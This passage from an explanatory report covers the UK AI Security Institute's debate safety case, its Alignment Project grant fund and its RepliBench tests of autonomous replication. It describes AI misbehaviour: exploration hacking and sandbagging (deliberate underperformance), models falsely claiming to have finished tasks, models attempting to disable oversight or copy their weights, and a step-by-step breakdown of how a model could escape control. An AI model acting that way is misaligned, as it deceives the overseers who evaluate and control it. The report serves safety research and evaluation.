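The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and 1% of them are wrong. If sabotage needs fifty bad actions, the company is safe, because the agent has only about ten. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assumed that the agent would choose those ten to do as much damage as possible. They also added a final check, in which another version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. None of this works where a single action could be catastrophic, and the team accepted that the most dangerous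 superhuman systems would probably be in such settings. It hoped that the argument could at least cover an earlier system, which might then help to align its successors.

Buhl and colleagues wrote their argument to find out where it would fail. They concluded that it "is not strong with current techniques", so it fails as a safety case.

### Why a false argument can win

The best-known weakness of debate is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments. Suppose a debater presents an argument with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The argument therefore probably fails to prove its conclusion, yet every step looks sound to a judge who examines the steps one at a time.

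An honest debater may be sure that the other side's argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and the honest debater picks a step at random, the judge will side with the dishonest debater 99 times out of 100. Training would then reward long arguments that are plausible but false.

Prime numbers provide an example in which the flaw provably exists. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but finding the numbers that divide it may be practically impossible, and some encryption depends on this. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, split all the smaller numbers into ranges and assert for each range that it contains no divisor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which.

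UK AISI acknowledged in the team's agenda that theory predicted this problem would keep debate training from producing even approximate honesty. An earlier solution by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras required the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. In the software example, the first system would have to document how every piece of its code works, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

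### What prover-estimator debate proves

In the newer protocol, the first system, called Alice or the prover, still breaks its answer into smaller claims. Its opponent, called Bob or the estimator, now only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

A debate begins with Alice's answer and Bob's estimate of the probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob estimates the probabilities of those claims, including how they depend on one another. Alice gains a reward if his new estimates don't fit his previous one and she correctly predicted the direction of his error. She then picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge. The reward at stake grows with every round, so an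 honest Alice who eventually wins it recovers more than she has lost.

In the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong, which implies that the argument fails, and that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. To score well, Alice has to show that he is badly wrong about a particular step, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She will probably pick a sound step, where Bob's estimate is off by just one percentage point, and score almost nothing.

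A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument. He could claim that each of 100 true steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, and Alice would struggle to prove him wrong about any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ times ε of changing.

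The paper gives the example of a review of medical studies, two-thirds of which find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, because an error in any step breaks it. The protocol works much better for conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than for long deductions. For mathematical claims, the paper instead suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check.

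The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn a guaranteed minimum reward on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness:** if Alice often answers wrongly, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward below that minimum, using only moderately more computation than she does. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

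Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol will reject some correct arguments but will not accept false ones. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual debate wrong. It also assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct.

The theorem is demanding. The minimum reward for a debate with d levels is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is only 1/256 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. The proof's bound on Bob's computation also rises steeply with the number of claims he must assess at once. The part of the formula that depends on this number is 128 for two claims but more than ten billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide a long argument into very small groups of claims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers in advance, so nobody can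 run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

The safety case of May 2025 relied on the protocol before it was published. The preprint followed in June, but its main theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem. This correction was the clearest result of 2026 for the team's own programme. It filled one of the gaps in the second claim, for stable arguments, but did not add support for the first claim.

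### Models that hold back, and judges who get it wrong

The gap in the first claim is what researchers call exploration hacking. A model that knows a strong counterargument might never use it, perhaps to keep people from learning of it. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so the model would never learn to use the counterargument. It would still appear to the developers to have learned all it could.

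The team proposed several ways to detect this. Developers could freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fell, it had probably been playing its best already. They could also have a trusted model produce many attempts and check whether any earned far more than the debater usually did. The team did not claim to have a solution, and expected to need new methods of looking inside models as well. But it thought the problem was more tractable than detecting "scheming" in general, because developers only need to determine whether the model is passing up rewards. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since tried to create the fault deliberately by producing models that persistently underperform in debates on some topics but not others.

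Unreliable judges are a problem for the second claim. Random mistakes should even out over many debates, but systematic ones will not, and a debater could learn to exploit them. The team proposed a protocol that assumes people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. It would test whether errors of that size could reverse the result, and report uncertainty if they could. The team conceded that this would still require some strong assumption about human judgement.

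The sketch also relies on an AI model to imitate the human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their views but did not help the weaker AI judges. This supports the team's hopes for human judges but casts doubt on using an AI model to imitate them.

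Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results for AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

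The improvement in peak accuracy was small, and it depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, even though debate is meant for explaining such flaws. Their experiment used a single critique or one exchange of replies, which is far simpler than the many-level debates in the team's theory.

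The contest between debaters may not be what helps. Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, re-examined experiments in which the critic produces several critiques and uses the most damaging one. Most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, and choosing the strongest added little except in one of the coding tests. The safety case depends on the contest because the threat of an opponent finding and punishing a lie is supposed to keep debaters honest.

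### The distance between theory and practice

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou present what they call the first end-to-end trial of prover-estimator debate with language models. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, yet describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. One trial can suggest that real training doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, though it can't refute the theorem itself.

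A different criticism, made in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from industries such as aviation without the practice behind it. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system. The criticism is fair for a case that a company writes just before release. It applies less to the debate sketch, which the team wrote before anyone had built the system and which includes training and checks throughout the system's use.

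The team never relied entirely on debate. One commenter on its agenda did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. A team member agreed that some of the ideas should be independent of debate, and added that the exercise had led them to think exploration hacking made up more of the alignment problem than they had previously thought. This is a reasonable defence of the method if the gaps it identifies also matter to other approaches. Exploration hacking clearly does, since it could undermine any training that relies on rewards.

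Much of the team's expertise has since left the institute. In 2026 Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts helped to found Resolution, a non-profit organisation for alignment research, and more colleagues from the alignment team joined them. The founders say debate is "useless" if the safe strategies exist in theory but practical training cannot reach them, which is the main gap in the safety case. They plan to combine debate with several other approaches, including learning theory, which might explain what training does reach. Irving doubts that any single approach is "all that likely to work". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation has $108 million from the American funder, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The full grant is larger than the institute's annual budget.

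## How does the Alignment Project choose and pay for research?

The alignment team's plan depended on researchers outside the institute, and the institute set up the Alignment Project to pay them. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute leads it, and the first partners were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the British public research funders UKRI and ARIA, Anthropic, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the private funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

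The fund was large for the field but not for a government. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The new fund was worth about $20 million, though some of its grants could run for two years. ARIA alone had already put £59 million into its own programme, Safeguarded AI.

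On 20 February 2026 ministers announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries, and a new funding total of £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and venture funds joined at the same time. Officials promised a second round that summer, but by August the institute no longer expected to hold one in 2026.

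### Two questions about "collective security"

Every project has to address at least one of two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems "from carrying out actions that pose risks to our collective security", even if they try to. The second is how to design AI systems that don't attempt such actions. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the AI Security Institute's post on a discussion site for alignment researchers, calls the first "AI control" and the second "AI alignment".

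Both questions describe misalignment in security terms. The institute seems to use "collective security" to mean the safety of the public at large. The term clearly doesn't have its usual diplomatic meaning here, which is a pact between states to defend one another. It can cover an agent that oversteps with no attacker behind it, because it depends on what the system does rather than what anyone intends. At the launch, Kyle also presented alignment research as part of "safeguarding our national security". Zico Kolter, one of the fund's advisers, defined the goal of alignment in almost the same words as the control question in a statement that AISI put on the fund's website.

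In practice, the wording excluded very little. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) confirmed that an application could cover sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users. Sycophancy is hard to see as a threat to collective security. Applicants could also propose work on governance or policy if it matched the fund's priorities. None of the five selection criteria required a separate argument about security.

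The institute wanted people from many fields, so it divided the problems by academic discipline. In *Our priority research areas*, it advised researchers to go straight to their own subject. The list, as given in Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, runs roughly from theory to experiment. It begins with information theory and cryptography, continues through economics, learning theory and cognitive science, and ends with work on real models, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), benchmarks and training methods. The institute said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

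For example, one of the institute's economics questions is how people could safely use an AI model they know is misaligned. AISI suggested starting from a 2011 model of persuasion by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, in which a sender with its own aims chooses what information a receiver will get, and the receiver then decides what to do. An AI system would differ from the usual sender because people can retrain it in response to its behaviour. If the system takes this into account, it may behave well merely to avoid being changed. The institute asked researchers to work out how this would alter the debate game, and whether a receiver who expects deception could design rules that still produce useful information.

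### What researchers can receive

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, subject to legal and financial checks. According to AISI, the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money.

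Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the partners could agree to larger ones. The usual maximum is five times that of the institute's Challenge Fund, an earlier scheme described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The money covers all eligible costs, including salaries. Researchers can't spend it on lobbying, training for their staff, or equipment meant mainly for use after the project.

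Projects could request computing power as well as cash. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which matters because experiments on large models can cost more than a university department can afford. Researchers also received help from the institute's staff. The alignment team would provide someone "to bounce ideas off" for the length of a project, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

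Start-ups working on alignment could instead raise venture capital from private investors, who would take a share of ownership in return. The institute's role is to connect the two. The AI Security Institute's February announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, lists a venture firm among the new partners but does not mention any completed investment.

Projects that AISI funds directly were meant to last four to six months, while those under the wider fund could last six to 24 months. Six months is short for basic theory and barely long enough to hire someone. One applicant complained that having to start within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable and start later.

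### From application to award

AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out the process for the first round, which went as follows:

1. By 10 September 2025, applicants sent in an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget.
2. Officials checked that the applicants were eligible. Research sponsors, who are experts at the institute, then judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver it.
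3. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for about four weeks to improve its plan and budget, and submitted a full application by 15 October.
4. A panel without the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.
5. The successful team's host organisation signed an agreement with whichever funder was paying. The institute's own agreement is "standard and not subject to negotiation", though other funders may set different terms.
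6. The team reports on its progress, typically in monthly calls with its sponsor, and receives its money monthly in arrears. At the end it submits a final report, which the institute checks against what the team had promised.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It says it shortlisted 101, roughly one in eight, for the full application stage and funded 60 of those. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%.

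Sponsors might favour teams they had helped, so the institute sensibly kept them off the final panel. But this rule applied only after the institute's own researchers had rejected seven out of eight proposals. The guidance gave 17 September as the date for results, so if the institute kept to its timetable, its staff assessed more than 800 proposals within a week of the deadline. Short proposals make that pace possible, but it leaves little time to judge unfamiliar ideas from people who have never worked on alignment, whom the alignment team most wanted to attract.

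The criteria were also in some tension with the team's plan for theorists to work on problems whose solutions might matter only for much more powerful systems. Applicants were asked for "clear, tangible outputs" and some thought about the needs of industry or regulators. However, AISI told them that it had no preference for immediate results over long-term ones, or for experiments over theory, and the projects it chose to publicise suggest that this was true.

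### Five funded projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build **Scientist AI**, a system that is safe by design. AISI says one part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. For example, if an anonymous forum post claims that a medicine is harmless, the system should learn that somebody made the claim, not that it is true. The hope is that a model trained this way will be less likely to pick up bad behaviour from what people write.

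LawZero also plans to use one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own. Debate also has one system check another, but it rewards the checker for winning. LawZero's approach avoids the risk that the checker will manipulate people to earn a reward. Its success depends on whether a system without goals can find mistakes well enough, and whether the written exchange reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer.

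Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying two branches of economics to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to produce a result the designer wants, such as auction rules that encourage honest bids. Information design is the study of who should know what. They want to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what people gain and lose as a result.

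The economists will also study "memory design", or how a developer's choices about what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. Unlike an employer, a developer can erase a system's memory or decide what goes into it. For instance, a developer might ask a system the same question many times without letting it remember its earlier answers, which would make it harder for the system to keep a false story consistent. If the approach works, it could be useful even for a misaligned system, so it is relevant to control as well as alignment.

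**More predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different sets of numbers can perform equally well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which set current optimisers will produce. This is a safety problem if some sets make the model aligned and others only make it appear aligned.

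Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. Developers could then know in advance how likely training is to reach different kinds of solution. The Stanford researchers will test the method on larger models and see whether changing part of the model's architecture makes the method faster. They also want to know whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This is the most ambitious step because it requires a way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, which a probability distribution does not provide.

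**A mathematical model of misalignment.** Benjamin Van Roy, also at Stanford, is trying to describe in general terms how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. His department's notice, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, gives only this outline. A successful model might show which conditions make the danger likely, which is hard to establish through experiments on individual AI models.

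**Learning what people want.** John Duchi leads a third Stanford project, "(Mis)aligned Preferences", with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and the three researchers want to find out what data an AI agent needs to reflect honest human preferences. The alignment team has a similar worry about judges who make systematic mistakes.

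These descriptions date from the announcement of the grants, so they give aims rather than results. Any project on the shortest timetable should have finished by late 2026, while the longest could continue into 2028. None of the five is primarily about debate, the subject of the alignment team's first safety case, so the fund is supporting a wider range of research than that safety case covered.

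### What the £27 million consists of

In February 2026 the UK government said that some £27 million "will now be made available" through the fund. By August, AISI said on the project's website that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. This is a stronger claim, because a fund can have money that it has not yet promised to anyone.

Both statements may be true. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said the company's grant would let the fund support more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved in the current round. At least part of the new money was therefore meant for the first 60 projects, and the partners may have committed all of it by August. But AISI also uses £27 million as the size of the whole fund, and the grants are unlikely to add up to exactly the same amount. The safest reading is that £27 million is the total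 support the partners have committed, most of it probably to first-round projects, and is an upper limit on the awards.

| Item | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fund at launch, July 2025 | Over £15 million | Total backing from the first partners |
| AWS credits | Up to £5 million | Computing time, not cash |
| OpenAI's contribution, February 2026 | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | A grant to the fund |
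| Other new backing, February 2026 | About £6.4 million | Remainder of the £12 million that the new partners added |
| Fund in February 2026 | Over £27 million | Total committed support |
| Awards to the first 60 projects | Up to about £27 million | Promises to researchers, who receive the money in arrears |

If the partners awarded the full £27 million to 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. It is not clear whether the total includes the £5 million in AWS credits. If it does, and researchers use all the credits, the average project gets about £367,000 in cash. Both figures are well within the advertised range. Researchers are paid only after they have done the work, so the amount they had received by any given date would be lower.

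The Alignment Project is more like a shared application form for many funders than an ordinary government grant scheme, because partners can pay directly for projects they choose. For example, four researchers in Canada received grants from a CIFAR programme for projects that count as part of the Alignment Project. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are researchers at Amii, a Canadian AI research institute (Amii, 2026).

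The public share of the money is unclear because the government did not break the total down by funder in either of its press releases. Microsoft's contribution is also undisclosed, as National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* reported. OpenAI provides about 21% of the £27 million total, so public money can make up no more than about 79%. If the total includes the AWS credits at their full value, the limit falls to about 61%. The true share must be lower, since Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropic funders have also contributed.

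### Money from AI developers

AI companies are therefore helping to pay for research into the dangers of their own products. A company might favour questions that are harmless to it, or discourage the publication of embarrassing results. It could also gain a reputation for responsibility at very little cost.

OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process, and the dates support this. The institute had published its research priorities almost seven months before OpenAI joined, and applications had closed in September, so OpenAI could not have influenced what the fund asked for or who applied. OpenAI also says it was paying for projects that others had already vetted. Another partner, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant.

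Anthropic and AWS were partners from the start, so the dates don't provide the same reassurance about them. Under the rules, each funder could score applications by its own criteria. Restrictions on publication were to be settled case by case, depending on the funder, and AISI advised researchers to check a funder's requirements before releasing their results. There is no sign that either company used these rules to block anything, but the independent panel can't be a complete safeguard if a funder may also apply its own criteria.

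Some of the advisers also have possible conflicts of interest. The seven-member advisory board includes Bengio, Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, before OpenAI had contributed anything. Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the grants. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but under the application rules, separate panels choose the projects. AISI also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. However, it presented LawZero's project as a highlight of the round without mentioning that Bengio advises the fund.

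All of this is less worrying than it would be for other types of research. A theorem about training doesn't test any company's product, so there is little for a funder to suppress. The research also does good only if developers use the results, and the fund's terms make this easier. Researchers own what they produce, but they give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it and to pass that right on to others.

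The greater risk is that the fund neglects research that could reach conclusions its backers would not welcome, such as evidence that nobody can make a certain kind of system safe. Its stated purpose is to develop "mitigations", which assumes that they exist. The rules did allow for work on new threats, and a general theory of misalignment such as Van Roy's could as easily produce unwelcome results as welcome ones. On balance, the safeguards look adequate for OpenAI's grant but rather loose for the founding companies.

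In the trade press, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the announcement to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its technology without depending on foreign companies. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asked whether spending on safety could keep up with the industry's growth. OpenAI called the fund one of the largest of its kind, a reasonable claim in February. Later that year, however, Resolution secured from a single philanthropic funder about three times as much money as the whole Alignment Project had.

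### The second round

The government promised in a February press release that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, and in March AISI was still telling researchers to expect it. By August, according to an updated notice on the fund's website, applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason with the notice. The first round may have used up the money, which would fit the claim that all £27 million had been awarded. Or the institute may have been short of people, since each shortlisted team needs a research sponsor and much of the alignment team left for Resolution in 2026. Those departures could also affect existing grants, because the institute had promised grant recipients expert support throughout their projects.

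In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The listed measures did not include a new round of alignment grants, so the extra money may not increase the fund.

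## How does the institute measure whether AI systems could escape human control?

The Alignment Project funds research that might prevent loss of control. The institute's own researchers also try to measure how close that danger is. Nobody can directly test whether an AI system could escape human control, so the researchers test whether a model can complete specific tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud computing company or installing a working copy of itself on a second machine.

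### From a feared accident to a list of tasks

The institute borrowed two methods from nuclear and aviation safety, which start from opposite ends of the problem. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to its causes, which they join with "and" or "or". Causes joined with "and" must all be present, so removing any one prevents the accident, while any one of the causes joined with "or" is enough to produce it.

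The other method, system-theoretic process analysis, is better suited to finding weaknesses in the controls. Suppose a developer can order a shutdown but relies on a monitoring report that arrives a day late. The model may do a great deal of damage in that day, even if the shutdown works. Testing the model alone would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in the developer's organisation. A fault tree is easier to turn into tests of a model, since its lowest branches can be actions the model has to take.

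AISI breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones and maps them on a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which no path leads back to its start. Unlike a tree, this kind of graph can show one skill contributing to several others. For instance, running commands on a remote machine helps with both installing a copy of a model and keeping it running. The team then builds a test for each smaller ability, often using mock websites and networks.

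Autonomous replication is the institute's most fully developed public example. A much simplified tree for it looks like this:

- **The accident:** a model makes copies of itself that people cannot shut down. For this to happen, the model has to do all four of the following.
  - **Obtain the weights:** it gets hold of the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy.
  - **Obtain resources:** it acquires money *or* computing power.
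  - **Replicate:** it gets a working copy running on new machines.
  - **Persist:** the copy keeps its access to those machines and stays out of human control for a long time.

The four branches come from *RepliBench*, an April 2025 post by the AI Security Institute about a benchmark (a standard set of tests) of the same name. The institute calls its method a modification of fault tree analysis, in which an engineer's tree usually ends in faults, such as a sticking valve. The institute's tree ends in skills instead, each with its own test.

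### What RepliBench tested

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. The institute's counts of the individual tasks range from 50 to 86 across its documents. In each task, an agent works towards a set goal without help inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Where possible, the researchers replaced outside services such as payment companies with simulations. They tested seven frontier models, and newer models have since overtaken all seven.

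| Branch | Example of a task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy a model's weights to another server, under several levels of security | Models struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtain resources | Open a simulated cloud account, or pass an identity check | Strong on cloud services, but every model failed the identity check |
| Replicate | Install copies on a network of machines, each able to repeat the task | Weak |
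| Persist | Set up a system for managing many machines, to a fixed specification | Weak |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when tested on their hardest versions. The measure was pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of passing a task on each attempt has about an even chance of passing at least once in ten. That suits a test for danger, where a single success might be enough, but a high score does not mean that the model is reliable.

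The models were good at tasks with clear, well-documented steps, such as renting a machine of the right size. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple version of the identity check that banks make before opening an account. The institute expected scores on this check to rise substantially, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

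The researchers tested the parts of replication only separately. They listed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work, and said the complexity of real systems made such tests hard to build. The AI Security Institute therefore cautioned that a model that can do all the tasks might still fail to replicate in practice, though a model that cannot do them all probably cannot replicate.

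This is the "inability" argument from the institute's work on safety cases, and it depends on the tree being correct. A model that fails a task under an "and" can't complete that branch, but if the task is under an "or", the model may have another way to proceed. Failing a bank's identity check is therefore less reassuring than failing to install a copy. The tree might also omit a route. Its first branch assumes that a copy needs its own weights, but an agent could start more agents that all use the same model through the developer's service. This would be a less serious loss of control, because the developer could stop all of them by cutting off access. However, four good defences against the theft of weights would not prevent it.

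To explain why these abilities matter, the institute also cited in the post experiments by other researchers in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights. It concluded that the main barrier to replication in the real world might be models' capabilities rather than their motivation. If so, a rising score on RepliBench is worrying even without evidence that models try to replicate unprompted. The institute uses separate tests of models' tendencies to investigate whether they do.

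### From under 5% to over 60%

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks replication scores over time and draws on two years of testing and more than 30 AI systems. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

These percentages cannot be compared with the scores from April. They are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, a stricter measure than pass@10, and they leave out nine of the evaluations. The dates are the models' release dates, since neither the institute nor the benchmark existed in early 2023. For some older models, the institute tested a later version than the one first released, which would make the early scores too high and the improvement look smaller than it was.

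Models have also improved on software tasks, which makes it less likely that the rise is peculiar to one benchmark. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40% of them. Replication requires many of the same skills, including planning a long task and recovering from mistakes.

The improvement was uneven. The leading models of summer 2025 did best at obtaining computing power and money, which come early in the process, but still struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. The AI Security Institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. In a separate summary, it added that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate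 or would try to on its own.

News reports and official statements emphasised different parts of this result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* highlighted the fast increase in self-replication abilities. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the early signs of autonomy had appeared "only in controlled experiments", and added that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the institute's tests. Taken literally, that last claim is too strong, because some models in the RepliBench tests had claimed, unprompted, to have finished tasks when they had done nothing. The institute itself concluded more narrowly that there was no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate or to underperform on purpose.

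### Why success at the parts is not success at the whole

If a model succeeds at each of the four branches 60% of the time, and success at one does not affect its chances at the others, its chance of completing all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. If replication needed 11 such steps, the chance would fall to about 0.4%.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one branch. A model that scores 90%, 90%, 60% and 0% on the four branches averages 60%, but it can't replicate at all. The 2025 models had similarly uneven scores, though less extreme.

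The same arithmetic is a reason for concern about the next few years. If the success rate on each branch rose from 60% to 90%, the chance of completing all four would rise fivefold, from 13% to 66%. People who watched only for successful replication would see very little for a long time and then a sudden change, so measuring each branch is useful even though the separate results don't add up to a measure of full replication.

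Real attempts would not match the calculation exactly. The same strength might help a model at every stage, making overall success more likely than the calculated figure. A model could also try repeatedly, and with ten complete attempts at 13% each, it would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. But a failed attempt on a real network might alert someone who would then prevent the next one, and the simulated tasks leave out much of this risk.

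The institute also found in other fields that models could do parts of a task but struggled to complete the whole. In biology, models could retrieve the pieces of DNA needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but failed to put them together in the right order. For one of its cyber ranges, or practice networks, the institute reported results for the first three of nine stages. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but rarely the other two, even though the institute scored each stage separately.

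That gap has since narrowed for cyber-attacks. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in spring 2026 the institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end, the second model to do so. This weakens any argument that models will keep failing at long sequences because they failed in 2025, but it does not show that they can now replicate themselves, which also requires other skills.

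### Why a low score can be misleading

Scores can also be too low, sometimes because of how testers set up the model. A model's performance depends on its scaffold, the software around it that provides tools and helps it organise its work. When the institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as much computing power to match the ordinary one's success rate. The institute does not always do this work for each model, and it often lacks the access needed to train a model further. It acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, especially in the hands of a determined attacker.

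Test results also depend on how much computing power an agent can use. Testers usually limit this, and the institute found in the summer of 2026 that a higher limit changed both the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. The institute said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). These findings concern cyber tasks, but the problem applies at least as much to replication, since an agent trying to establish itself on new machines might keep working for far longer than a test allows.

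Other low scores come from the model's behaviour. In the RepliBench tests, some models stopped early despite instructions to continue, and others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed they were in a simulation and then refused to go on. Refusals are welcome in a product, but they prevent evaluators from finding out whether the model could have done the task.

Later work suggests hiding the nature of a test is difficult. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. If models behave differently when they know who is testing them, an evaluation can give misleading results even when every simulated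 service works as planned.

The most worrying cause of a low score would be sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In the Trends Report, the institute measured this as an ability in its own right and confirmed that some models, including ones well behind the frontier, could sandbag subtly when told to. It also compared two ways of detecting sandbagging: a monitor that read the model's answers and written reasoning, and a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity.

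For small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods lost accuracy when the institute tried them on a larger model doing a more complex task that involved using tools. One likely reason is that models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to tell from deliberate ones.

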